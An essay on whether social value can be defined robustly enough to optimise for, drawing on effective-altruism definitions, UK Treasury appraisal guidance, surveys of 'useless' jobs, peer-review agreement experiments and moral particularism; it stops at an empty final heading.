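# Whether social value can be defined robustly enough to be optimised for

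## What a definition must do before it can serve as a target

Social value is how good a piece of work or an outcome is for everyone it affects, as distinct from what it pays or costs the person who does it. Governments use the idea to choose between public projects, foundations use it to choose between grants, and some people use it to choose a career. Almost anyone can say, without a theory, whether a nurse or a telephone fraudster on the same pay does more for other people. Other comparisons are harder, and there is no agreed way to make them. In *Measuring Social Value*, Geoff Mulgan (2010) drew on his years running policy and strategy for the British prime minister Tony Blair. He found hundreds of competing methods for calculating social value and few people who used any of them to guide decisions. No agreed definition ranks all possible work so that someone could simply choose whatever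 comes top. Whether a definition could do so is a question partly for ethics and partly for welfare economics, which judges arrangements by how well off they leave people.

### Recognising, stating and maximising

Suppose a charitable fund has £120,000 and three applications, each for the whole sum. The first would pay a childminder's wages for four years. The second would pay a programmer for two years to maintain a free library of ready-made code that many other programs rely on. The third would pay a mathematician for two years to work on a problem in pure mathematics with no known use.

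The trustees can use intuition to recognise social value in all three applications, and to see that a fourth, to build a second copy of the same library under a new name, would waste the money. They can also use it to rank similar proposals. For example, the same childminder at the same wage does more good with five children than with two, provided the care stays as good.

Saying what social value is requires a separate ability. A trustee may be quite sure about the duplicate library but have no answer when a colleague asks what makes work valuable in general.

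Maximising social value requires still more. It needs a target, the quantity or ranking to be made as high as possible (mathematicians call it the objective function), and an optimiser, such as a committee, ministry or computer program, that searches the available options for the one that scores highest. The optimiser's choice is the best only if it is at least as good as every other option, so that claim is unsupported if even one option has not been judged. A fund that could support any combination of thirty small proposals faces over a billion possible packages, and even if the budget rules out most of them, no committee will read the rest. The trustees therefore need a rule that extends their verdicts to packages they will never look at and to proposals nobody has yet thought of.

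Without such a rule, the trustees cannot give a reason for funding the childminder over the library. They also cannot say how many more users the library would need to rank above the childminder, or hand the search to an assistant and trust the results.

### Five tests

A definition that someone could safely use as a target would have to pass five tests.

1. It agrees with considered judgements, the ones people hold after reflection, with the facts in front of them and nothing of their own at stake. A definition that puts the fraudster above the nurse has failed.
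2. It ranks all the options. A complete ranking settles, for any two options, which is better or that they are equally good. A partial ranking leaves some pairs undecided, as the trustees' does.
3. It does not contradict itself. The trustees might put the childminder above the library because the need is in plain view, the library above the mathematics because it already has users, and the mathematics above the childminder because a theorem lasts for ever. Each reason is respectable. Together they form a circle in which every application loses to another.
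4. Someone can measure it, with information available before the decision. Where they cannot measure the value directly, people turn to a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use as the target in its place, such as the number of times programmers download the library.
5. It stays accurate under optimisation pressure, that is, when the optimiser searches hard and widely for high scores. Downloads may track usefulness well enough among today's libraries. Once grants depend on them, a maintainer can write a script that downloads the library all night, a case of what economists call Goodhart's law. A robust definition is one whose highest-scoring options are still good after a strong optimiser has searched for them.

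A definition can easily pass some of these tests. Alphabetical order by applicant's surname ranks everything consistently and is trivial to measure. "Fund whatever is best for everyone" fits every considered judgement but gives the trustees nothing to measure. The tests of agreement and robustness are also easy to confuse. Agreement is about cases people have already thought about, whereas robustness is about the cases a search finds, which tend to be strange when the search is intensive.

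### Definitions in use

Benjamin Todd gives two candidate definitions in *What is social impact?* (2023), published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The simple one defines a person's social impact as the number of people whose lives they improve, and by how much, over the long term. The more careful one is promoting "total expected wellbeing — considered impartially, over the long term".

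Nearly every word in that definition needs defining. "People" includes any being whose experience matters morally, so many animals count, and perhaps one day conscious machines will too, though 80,000 Hours admits it does not know how much weight each should get. "Improve" needs an account of what makes a life go well, which Todd says could be good states of mind, the fulfilment of desires, or a set of goods such as friendship, knowledge and health. He adds that the choice between these accounts rarely changes which global problems look most important, because the three tend to increase or decrease together. That seems right for a children's disease but is less clear for pure mathematics, since knowledge can count directly as one of the goods in a life, whereas on the states-of-mind view it counts only through what people feel.

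The rest of the wording involves further decisions. To say that the fund improves lives, the trustees must compare what happens with the grant to the counterfactual, what would have happened without it, since a software company might have paid the programmer anyway. "How much" requires a unit. "Total" means adding across everyone who will ever live, though 80,000 Hours says it is not certain of that rule. "Expected" means weighting each possible result by its probability. "Impartially" and "over the long term" together mean that a benefit counts no less when it goes to a stranger or someone not yet born.

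Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the childminder improves five children's lives by one unit each, for a total of 5. The library makes life slightly easier for two million people. If each gains a millionth of a unit, the total is 2, and if each gains a hundred-thousandth, it is 20. If the mathematics has a one in 100,000 chance of improving a million lives by a tenth of a unit, its expected total is 1, and if the chance is one in 10,000, it is 10. The childminder ranks first on the lower figures and last on the higher ones. No trustee has a considered judgement about whether a slightly more reliable program is worth a millionth of a unit or a hundred-thousandth.

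Todd does not rely on the definition alone, either. 80,000 Hours tells readers not to do anything that seems very wrong to common sense for the sake of more impact, because this restraint probably increases impact in the long run and because the definition may have left something out. This is sensible advice, but it would be awkward as part of a target, because it means that the highest-scoring option may be one to refuse, and that the decision to refuse depends on the same intuition the definition was meant to replace. Todd presents his wording as tentative and practical, and it may be good enough for his purpose. He thinks some careers do hundreds of times more good than others, and a difference that large can be clear even when the units are quite vague.

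Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the uses of time and money that do the most good. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, describes its idea of the good as "tentatively impartial and welfarist", meaning that wellbeing is what counts and everyone's counts equally. His exact condition is that two worlds containing the same finite set of individuals are equally good if the individuals in one can be paired one to one with those in the other so that both members of every pair have the same level of wellbeing.

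Suppose Ann's wellbeing is 8 and Ben's is 3 in world A, and the levels are swapped in world B. MacAskill's condition makes the worlds equally good, because each person in A can be paired with someone at the same level in B, and it doesn't matter who has which life. If both are at 5 in world B instead, no such pairing works and the condition doesn't rank the worlds. MacAskill leaves such cases open deliberately, to include utilitarians, who add wellbeing up, prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains for the worse off, and egalitarians, who care about the gaps between people. By using the word "total", Todd has already chosen among these views. As a target, MacAskill's condition would fail the ranking test almost everywhere, but he compares his work to engineering and aims for a concept broad enough for many moral views and definite enough to be useful. He points out that white supremacists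 could count as effective altruists if any view of the good qualified. Allowing only one theory would remove most of the movement's appeal and misdescribe its members.

The condition rules out valuing art or biodiversity for their own sake, or counting compatriots for more than foreigners. So the fund's mathematician can appeal only to the theorem's effect on somebody's wellbeing. In a 2015 survey that MacAskill cites, 52.5 per cent of the movement's leaders wanted welfarism and impartiality in the definition and 25 per cent did not. He calls welfarism a working assumption, which rests on the belief that, at present, the best ways of raising wellbeing are broadly the best ways of doing good. Because that belief is about present opportunities, an optimiser powerful enough to change them could not take it for granted.

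HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, says a proposal has social value so far as it benefits people who live in the United Kingdom. It counts everything that affects their wellbeing, from health and security to justice and the climate. MacAskill's condition rules out that preference for residents. A software library with most of its users abroad might do well under his approach and badly under the Treasury's.

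The Treasury also does not treat its definition as a target in the strict sense. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2022)*, an earlier edition, referred to developing proposals in a way that "optimises" social value, but said the guide was not "a mechanical or deterministic decision-making device". London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* reports that, under the current edition, value for money is a balanced judgement that no single headline metric determines.

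### Mulgan's diagnosis

Mulgan thinks the main obstacle to measuring social value is the assumption that it is objective, fixed and stable. People disagree about which outcomes they want. Many would send offenders to prison even where the alternatives cost less and do more good, and a table of costs and benefits will not change their minds. People also disagree about how much future benefits should count. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit worth £100 in fifty years counts for less than £9 today, which would nearly rule out the mathematics application, but many countries use a very low rate or none at all for health. Mulgan also complains that promoters of these metrics want to use one number to account to outsiders, run the organisation and assess its effect on society.

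His alternative treats value as something that arises between supply and demand. Someone must be willing to pay for a service, and the service must be effective, affordable and feasible. He and his colleagues at the Young Foundation built a tool along these lines for the National Health Service. Users score each proposal from 0 to 5 on items under four headings (strategic fit, health outcomes, savings and risk) and record how reliable the evidence is. The designers deliberately did not combine these into a single number, so if one proposal does better on health and another on savings, somebody still has to judge between them.

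This explains rather well why managers ignore the metrics, but it is weaker as an account of what value is. The fund is itself the party willing to pay, so a trustee who learns that value depends on what funders will pay for still has to decide what the fund should pay for. Mulgan also urges foundations to help homeless people, migrant workers and people with mental illnesses, who have clear needs but lack the money and power to turn them into demand. To see a failing there, one needs some idea of value that does not depend on a buyer. Variation rules out one fixed price list for everybody, but it does not rule out a definition, since a definition can take the time, the place and the people concerned as inputs.

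In *Measuring social value*, a report for the think tank Demos, Wood and Leighton (2010) offered a more practical explanation. They argued that charities needed a basic, universal standard for measuring outcomes before they tried anything as elaborate as "social return on investment", which compares estimated social benefits with costs. Both explanations could be true, and a common standard of record-keeping would help the fund in either case. In a later article Mulgan, by then head of the innovation foundation Nesta, still called the available methods crude. He recalled that until the 1990s international accounting conventions assumed that public provision was worth what it cost. Under that convention, the fund's three applications and the duplicate library would each be worth exactly £120,000.

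### The claim under examination

The claim is that nobody can optimise for social value without a definition of it. "Definition" here means any rule or procedure that gives a verdict on each pair of options, which could even be a panel of judges if the panel were quick and consistent enough. "Optimise" means finding an option at least as good as every other within reach. More precisely, unless some rule or procedure passes the five tests, nobody can pick the best available option with good grounds for believing it is the best, though they might pick it by luck. The usual view in the theory of rational choice has a similar condition. *Optimization and Beyond*, the Isaac Levi Prize essay for 2023, describes it as the view that agents ought to choose the best alternative when one is defined.

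In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) argues that reasoning about a choice can be complete without finding such an alternative. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. If x and y are both better than z, but neither x nor y is at least as good as the other, then x and y are both maximal and nothing is optimal. The fund is in much the same position, with three applications that are all better than the duplicate library but that the trustees cannot rank against one another. On Sen's account, the trustees can reasonably fund any of the three.

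Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information might close it, but other gaps remain even when reasoning has gone as far as it can. He imagines a man who can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After full reflection, the man judges neither rescue to be at least as good as the other.

Sen's distinction narrows the claim but does not refute it. On any finite list, a complete ranking has an optimal option if it is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A transitive partial ranking still has a maximal option. A circular ranking like the trustees' has neither an optimal nor a maximal option. But the value of identifying a maximal option depends on the comparisons behind it. If the trustees could not compare any two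 applications, every application would be maximal, including the one for the duplicate library.

People who claim that nothing can be optimised without a definition often make the stronger claim that nothing can be improved without one. The stronger claim would imply the weaker, since someone who can never tell better from worse can never identify the best, but the weaker does not imply the stronger. To improve on what they fund now, the trustees need only one sound comparison with one alternative, whereas to optimise they need a choice at least as good as everything else they could have done. Sen points out that Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for the abolition of slavery without needing to agree first on what a perfectly just society would look like.

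## How far people agree on which work is socially valuable

If equally well-informed people disagree about which of two pieces of work is more valuable, it is hard to call either ranking sound. A definition of social value can also match people's considered judgements only to the extent that people share them. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence on how far people agree, mostly while studying other questions.

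### What workers think of their own jobs

In *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*, the anthropologist David Graeber (2013) accepted that there is no objective measure of social value, and said he would not tell anyone who felt useful that they were wrong. He relied instead on people who think their own work is pointless, such as a school friend who had become a corporate lawyer and said his job contributed nothing and should not exist. In a later book, quoted by Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022) in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, Graeber defined a bullshit job as paid work so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, though they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. In Clouette and Graeber's interview for *Harvard Design Magazine*, he said such a worker is fairly confident that the world would be no worse, and perhaps slightly better, if the job disappeared.

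In the 2013 essay, Graeber also tests other people's jobs by imagining that everyone who does them has vanished. Without nurses, refuse collectors or mechanics there would be trouble at once, but he was not sure how anyone would suffer without lobbyists, telemarketers or actuaries. The two tests can conflict. An actuary who is certain that people's pensions depend on her has a useful job by the first test and a doubtful one by the second. The second test also removes a whole occupation, so it is little help in judging whether one more nurse or actuary would be useful.

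Graeber expected between 20 and 50 per cent of jobs to be pointless, and a British poll by YouGov (2015) seemed to support him. In the poll, 37 per cent of workers said their job was not making a meaningful contribution to the world, 50 per cent said it was and 13 per cent were unsure. Graeber then argued that useful work done in support of pointless jobs is wasted too, which raised his estimate to more than half. Soffia and colleagues point out that this contradicts his principle that workers know best. A cleaner in a lobbyist's office who thinks the cleaning is pointless is already included in the 37 per cent, and counting one who thinks it is useful means overruling her.

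Other researchers found much lower figures. Dur and Van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used an international survey that asked workers whether they agreed that their job was useful to society. Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, which asks how often people feel they are doing useful work, and Zhou, Davies and colleagues, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, analysed answers to the same question in the United Kingdom. Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, used American data. YouGov has also repeated its own question, in Britain in *Overall, one third of Britons* (2024) and in the United States in *Meaningful Jobs* (2025).

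| Source | Workers asked | Answer counted as "useless" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Britain, 2015 | Job is not making a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| YouGov | 5,889 in Britain, 2024 | The same | 33% |
| YouGov | 613 in the US, 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Walo | 1,811 in the US, 2015 | Never or rarely feels that the work is useful and has a positive impact on community and society | 19% |
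| Dur and Van Lent | Over 27,000 in 37 countries, 2015 | Disagrees that "My job is useful to society" | 8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5,465 in the UK, 2023–24 | Never or rarely has the feeling of doing useful work | 5% |
| Soffia and colleagues | 29,784 employees in the EU, 2015 | The same | 4.8% |

The clearest comparison is within the United Kingdom, where two surveys at about the same time gave 33 per cent and 5 per cent. Opinions are unlikely to have differed that much between the surveys, so most of the gap must come from the method. The wording matters, because somebody who sells shoes may reasonably think she is useful to her customers without thinking she contributes to "the world". The answer options matter too. YouGov offered yes, no and not sure, while the other survey offered five frequencies from "never" to "always" and did not count workers who chose "sometimes" as having useless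 jobs. Dur and Van Lent found that 17 per cent of workers neither agreed nor disagreed that their job was useful. Without a middle option, these people must choose a side or say they are unsure.

YouGov's American poll shows the effect within a single group. 20 per cent of workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, but only 3 per cent said that none of the job was meaningful, and another 2 per cent were not sure. So at least three-quarters of those who said their job made no meaningful contribution still found some meaning in it. That meaning might have been purely personal, but few of these jobs look like the completely pointless ones in Graeber's definition.

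The results by occupation are partly reassuring, because health workers and teachers rarely call their jobs useless, however the question is worded. Dur and Van Lent found shares at or close to zero for both groups, and Soffia and colleagues found between 1 and 2 per cent. Even under YouGov's demanding question, the British figures for 2024 were 13 per cent in medical and health services and 16 per cent in education, compared with 53 per cent in both retail and financial services.

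The jobs that workers more often call useless show less of a pattern. Graeber expected lawyers to report useless work and refuse collectors not to. In the European data, 1.3 per cent of legal, social and cultural professionals reported useless work, against 9.7 per cent of refuse workers and others in elementary jobs. Walo's American results fit Graeber better. The University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* reports that workers in finance and sales were more than twice as likely to call their jobs socially useless as other workers with similar amounts of routine, autonomy and good management.

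Both findings could be right, because workers' answers partly reflect how their employers treat them. Zhou and colleagues found that 44 per cent of workers with strong support from their managers always felt they were doing useful work, compared with 19 per cent of those with little support. A refuse collector with a bad manager may say his work is useless when he mostly means that nobody appreciates it, even though he keeps the street just as clean as he would under a good one. Walo's adjustment removes some of this effect, though he too warns that the answers depend on things unrelated to how useful the work is.

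These surveys also have a more basic limit as evidence of agreement, because each person judged only their own job. Every worker in a country could call their own job useful and still think their neighbours' jobs were a waste of time. In 2025 YouGov did ask 1,122 American adults about other people's work, though without naming occupations. It found that 43 per cent thought all or most jobs in the country made a meaningful contribution, 23 per cent thought about half did, and 25 per cent thought only some or none did. Answers differed by politics. Among liberals, 48 per cent thought most women's jobs were meaningful and 37 per cent thought most men's were, while among conservatives the figures were 42 and 50 per cent.

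### Lists of essential workers

In the spring of 2020, governments closing workplaces to slow the spread of covid-19 had to judge which jobs should carry on. The British government published a list of key workers on 19 March, mainly to settle whose children could still go to school. It covered health and social care, teaching and childcare, food, transport, policing and utilities, but also essential bank staff, public-service broadcasters and some religious staff. Of the fund's three applicants, the childminder would probably have qualified and the programmer might have, but the mathematician would not.

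Graeber would have agreed with much of the list, which included his examples of nurses and refuse collectors. But it was hard to use the list to decide who counted as a key worker. Christine Farquharson, Imran Rasul and Luke Sibieta (2020), in *Key Workers: Key Facts and Questions*, estimated that it covered about 22 per cent of people in work. The Office for National Statistics (2020), in *Coronavirus and key workers in the UK*, put the figure at 33 per cent, or 10.6 million people. Both teams started from the government's categories, but they had to match phrases about necessary goods and key public services to the job and industry codes used in labour surveys. They did this differently, so several million people counted as key workers in one estimate but not the other.

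In the United States the federal list of essential workers was only advisory, and the states wrote their own orders. Celine McNicholas and Margaret Poydock (2020), in *Who Are Essential Workers?*, counted about 55 million essential workers, roughly a third of the workforce. Every list included hospitals and food shops. Pennsylvania closed its state-run liquor stores, while New York let its liquor shops stay open. Florida allowed professional sports and media productions with a national audience to continue, so World Wrestling Entertainment could keep filming. Businesses also had a reason to claim they were essential. The video-game chain GameStop told its American shops to stay open as essential retail, then shut them to customers a few days later.

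Some of this variation was reasonable, because local conditions differed. But the lists covered only work that would be missed within days or weeks, which is a narrower question than the one the fund faces and excludes most research, however valuable it turns out to be. Each kind of work was also either on a list or not, so putting an intensive-care nurse and a bank clerk in the same category does not imply that they contribute equally, and does not help somebody choose between them.

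### Two panels, one proposal

Experiments on peer review show what happens when two groups of informed people judge exactly the same piece of work, which surveys and lists do not. Reviewers assess the quality and likely importance of research, which is only part of its social value. But they are experts with the full proposal or paper in front of them, so how far they agree is a fair guide to how much agreement careful judgement can produce.

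In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that both committees judged, they agreed to reject 101 and accept 22, and they disagreed about the other 43. They therefore disagreed on 26 per cent of the papers, compared with about 39 per cent if they had accepted the same number at random. But most of the agreement was about rejections. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

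Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the experiment, later examined how often the papers had been cited in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They found that rejected papers with higher review scores tended to receive more citations, but found no such relationship among accepted papers. Citations are a crude measure of value, but this suggests that reviewers could tell weak papers from decent ones but could not rank the good ones.

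The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. Their analysis also suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary. This matters for anyone who wants to maximise value, because picking the single best option means choosing among the strongest candidates, where the reviewers agreed least.

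In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Statistically, two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than two reviewers of different applications, so the score depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

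The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in the experiment, so none was plainly bad, and the result doesn't show that experts can't recognise good medical research. Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee (2021) explain in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* that standard measures of agreement compare the differences between applications with the differences between reviewers. If a study includes only the strongest applications, these differ little in quality, and measured agreement can fall to zero even if the same reviewers would agree quite well across the full range. A funder might still find zero agreement alarming, since it often has to choose between applications of about this quality.

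### Disagreement about facts and about values

People who rank two jobs differently may disagree about what the jobs do or about how much the effects matter. Dur and Van Lent give financial advice as an example of work that may harm the people who pay for it. Two people who disagree about whether a particular adviser's clients end up richer could in principle settle the question by looking at enough accounts. Suppose they agree that the clients gain £1 million between them, entirely at the expense of less well-advised investors. If one thinks the clients deserve their gains and the other thinks moving money around produces no net benefit, they may still disagree about whether the adviser has done any good, and looking at more accounts will not settle that.

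The surveys cannot separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values, because respondents did not all have the same facts when they judged the jobs. American liberals and conservatives may differ about the worth of men's and women's jobs because they value different things or because they are picturing different jobs. The key-worker lists also mixed questions of fact, such as whether shops would run out of food if banks closed, with questions mostly of value, such as whether public worship is a necessity.

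In the NIH experiment, Pier and colleagues counted the strengths and weaknesses each reviewer listed, and found that reviewers who listed similar numbers of each still gave different scores. Some reviewers may have used the scale more generously, which training could correct. Others may have cared more about originality than about sound methods, a difference that more information about the applications would not have removed.

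People agree about the social value of some work but not all. There is good evidence that they agree about nurses and teachers, and about research weak enough for two committees to reject it independently. They agree much less about shop work and finance, or about which of two strong proposals is better, and some of that disagreement would probably remain even if everyone had the same facts. This limits how far we can test a definition of social value by checking it against people's considered judgements. Two definitions could both rank nurses above telephone fraudsters, as nearly everyone would, but rank the fund's three applications in opposite orders, and we couldn't tell which definition was right because people don't share a judgement about those applications.

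## Whether a judgement made case by case can be written as a rule

Where people agree about the value of work, somebody should be able to write down what they agree on. One rule that sounds right at first is that work is socially valuable if it does others more good than harm. The nurse's work passes this test, but the telephone fraudster's fails because only he gains from his calls.

### Repairing a definition

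The trustees could see that the duplicate library was a waste of money, but it satisfies the rule too. Programmers would download it, it would work, and the time it saved them could easily be worth more than £120,000. It is a waste only because they could have used the original. So the trustees amend the rule: work is socially valuable if it leaves others better off than they would have been without it.

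Suppose a lifeguard spends the summer on a beach where nobody gets into difficulty. Under the amended rule, her work had no value because it left nobody better off, but the council would be right to hire her again. The trustees decide that work has value if a well-informed person would have expected it, before it began, to leave others better off.

Next, somebody leaks a singer's medical records online, and two million people enjoy reading them for ten minutes each. The singer suffers badly, but two million small pleasures can add up to more than one person's misery. Almost nobody would call this valuable work, so the trustees exclude any benefit that depends on wronging someone. One of them objects that "wronging" is itself a moral term, and suggests excluding benefits that depend on publishing private information without consent. But that would also exclude the benefit of a reporter printing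 a minister's bank statements to prove that he took bribes. To include it, they have to add "unless publication is in the public interest", and the public interest is very close to what they were trying to define.

Finally, a designer makes a phone game that people play for three hours a day. The players would be annoyed to lose it, but many later wish they had never started. Whether the game leaves them better off depends on what "better off" means. The trustees define it by the benefits that people would endorse on reflection, and then have to decide how much reflection is enough and who has done it properly.

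The rule now reads: work is socially valuable if a well-informed person would expect it to leave others better off than they would have been without it, in ways they would endorse on reflection, leaving out any benefit that depends on wronging someone. It is much better than the original. Someone with no idea of social value could apply some of the repairs, since whether programmers already had a library is a question of fact, and what a well-informed person would have expected is a question about evidence. But to apply "wronging", "public interest" and "on reflection", the trustees must use the kind of judgement they wanted the rule to replace. They also relied on that judgement at every step of writing the rule, because they changed it whenever it disagreed with their intuition. The rule also only sorts work into valuable and not valuable, so it probably passes the childminder, the library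 and the mathematician without ranking them.

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone draws up a code of conduct, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong, even though they have not changed their mind about anything. Aristotle had similarly said that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part.

### Arguments that no rule will do

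A few failed repairs don't prove that the next one will fail. Several philosophers have tried to show that it must, for different reasons.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good" in other terms. A person who understands both "good" and "increases pleasure" can still sensibly ask whether something that increases pleasure is good, whereas a person who asks whether bachelors are unmarried has not understood the word "bachelor". Moore concluded that "good" does not mean "increases pleasure", and that the same question would remain open for any other definition, as it certainly does for the trustees' rule.

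The usual reply is that people once sensibly asked whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, and a target only has to pick out the right options. Moore made a similar distinction himself, since he thought "good" was indefinable but had no objection to describing which things are good. He ended the book by naming affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty as by far the most valuable. So his argument is no real obstacle to the trustees, though it may explain why no definition of value ever feels final.

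McDowell's argument is a greater threat because it concerns which things fall under a concept as well as what the word means. His example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right, and it doesn't matter that someone else will be upset. To be reliably kind, a person must notice rights as well as feelings and judge which should decide the matter. Since any consideration can turn up alongside any other, McDowell thinks nobody can separate kindness from the rest of good judgement and give it its own rule. The singer's medical records are a case of this sort, since the readers' pleasure is real but isn't what matters.

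McDowell also thinks people expect a rule because of a prejudice that being consistent means following a principle someone could write down. In an example he borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes the correct numbers up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008. The pupil believes he is carrying on in the same way, and everything he wrote up to 1,000 is compatible with that, because any finite run of behaviour fits more than one rule. In McDowell's view, people agree on how to carry on because they share a "form of life", which includes a common sense of what is similar to what, what is funny and what is outrageous. If arithmetic depends on shared reactions, then ethics is no less rational for depending on them too. This is a good reason to think that consistent people don't need a formula, but it doesn't show that no formula exists, and there obviously is one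 for adding 2.

McDowell also claims that evaluative concepts have no shape that someone could see from outside the evaluative outlook. Olle Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs this claim from a paper McDowell published in 1981. An observer might study a community without trying to understand why its members admire what they admire. McDowell doubts that she could always learn to predict which new actions they would describe with their word for some virtue. If she could not, the actions may have nothing in common that she could detect. Peter Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Someone who grew up in Chinese society would see this as filial piety. A visitor might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common,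 and still not know why anyone calls them pious.

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought this was plainly false. He said that someone who does not value kindness can still predict well whom other people will call kind. Blomberg answers that Hare assumes "kind" already has a purely descriptive sense that this person can apply to new cases, which is what McDowell denies. McDowell also accepts that someone can predict a community's verdicts without sharing its admiration. His argument is about an observer who has not even tried to make sense of that admiration. But Blomberg finds McDowell's argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often, since it depends on an intuition about an observer whom nobody has met. Someone could test that intuition, for instance with a program trained on people's verdicts.

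In any case, a definition could still work despite some shapelessness. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that tin openers are physical objects, but physics has no way of grouping them together. A shopkeeper can still stock them because she knows what they are for. Likewise, the trustees can use words such as "health" and "friendship", which are not terms of physics. They have a problem only if the definition needs words such as "valuable" or "wrong".

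Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, describes particularism as the position that there are few or no true moral principles and that good judgement does not need them. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, argues for it mainly on the grounds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another, or make no difference. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. The trustees have already met an example of this, since having more users makes the software library more valuable but having more readers makes publishing the medical records worse.

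But someone can write such a switch into a rule, such as "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a parallel case, a principle against killing. When somebody objects that killing in self-defence can be permissible, a supporter of principles adds an exception for it. Particularists reply that the features of the case, not the principle, determine whether the killing was wrong, even when the principle gives the right answer. The trustees can accept this claim about what makes actions wrong and still want a rule that gives the right answers. To show that they can't have one, Dancy would also need to show that the exceptions never end, and the fact that reasons change with context doesn't establish that.

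In 1956 W. B. Gallie proposed that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are "essentially contested". People use such a concept to praise something that has several parts, which they can weigh differently. Each side knows that others use the word in another way, but all of them trace their use back to some shared example. Gallie imagined a championship with no agreed scoring, in which each team has its own style of play and its supporters think that style is the best. Argument never settles which style is best, but it can still be worthwhile because it may make every team play better.

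Social value fits this description fairly well. Nearly everyone accepts the nurse as an example, but 80,000 Hours and the Treasury disagree about whose benefits count, and neither misuses the term. McDowell and Dancy give the trustees reason to doubt that a definition can be written, but on Gallie's account they could write several and would have no neutral way to choose between them.

### The argument from learning

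Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give the strongest reply to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with someone who hears that an action broke a promise, and thinks it wrong. She learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right. Then she learns that many more people died as a result, and decides it was wrong after all. She has changed her mind twice, as Dancy would expect, but each time because of a descriptive fact, and anyone can follow why.

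Their main argument, which Tsu sets out, is about how people learn concepts. People learn the word "game" from a limited number of examples, and can then say whether a new activity is a game, not a game or a borderline case. They do the same with "right", and presumably with "socially valuable". Something must allow them to judge new cases from old ones, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that it is a pattern in the examples, which people have picked up even if it is enormously complicated and they can't put it into words.

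The pattern can be a combination of properties, even if no single property is shared by all the examples. Chess and tennis both have a winner, tennis and catch both need a ball, and catch and skipping both test coordination. None of these properties is true of all four games, but each game has at least one of them, and someone could learn that pattern and try it on a fifth activity. The pattern would need refining, since a job interview also has a winner. A list of the four games would fit them just as well, but wouldn't help classify a fifth activity.

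Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to what they regard as a platitude, that words apply to things because of how those things are. People who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who object to contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. These demands are fair only if a moral difference between two cases requires some other difference between them. They argue that it would be incredible for people to apply the word "right" so consistently if the actions they call right had no pattern in common.

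Tsu defends the particularists and describes other ways people might learn a concept. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin, which suggests they compare new cases with typical examples rather than check for a property that all birds share. John Horty explains the same ability with defaults, such as "birds fly", which people drop when they learn that a bird is a penguin. Tsu adds that people apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

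These are good objections to the idea that all birds, or all right actions, must have some single thing in common. They are less effective against the idea of a rule, if a rule is any procedure that takes a description of an option and gives a verdict. "Call it a bird if it is enough like a robin" is such a procedure, and so is a list of defaults with their exceptions. A programmer could write either. McDowell's view is harder to accommodate, because it allows that wrong actions may have nothing in common except how people with a shared form of life respond to them. Even then, asking those people is a procedure, but it would leave the trustees judging packages one at a time, which they wanted a rule to avoid.

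The argument from learning has a different weakness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer a pattern from the fact that people apply a concept consistently, so the inference works only where people are consistent. People are consistent about nurses and fraudsters, but the experts who scored strong applications for medical research were not. If each of those experts had learned a pattern, they had learned different ones. Tsu mentions that some experimental work suggests people may have no clear moral concepts at all, only inclinations that don't fit together. The trustees who ranked the childminder, the library and the mathematics in a circle were in that position.

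Past agreement also does not guarantee future agreement. Two trustees who have agreed about every past grant, as the pupil and his teacher agreed up to 1,000, may still disagree about the next proposal, particularly if a wide search has turned up something neither of them had imagined.

### Whether a pattern people can learn must be short

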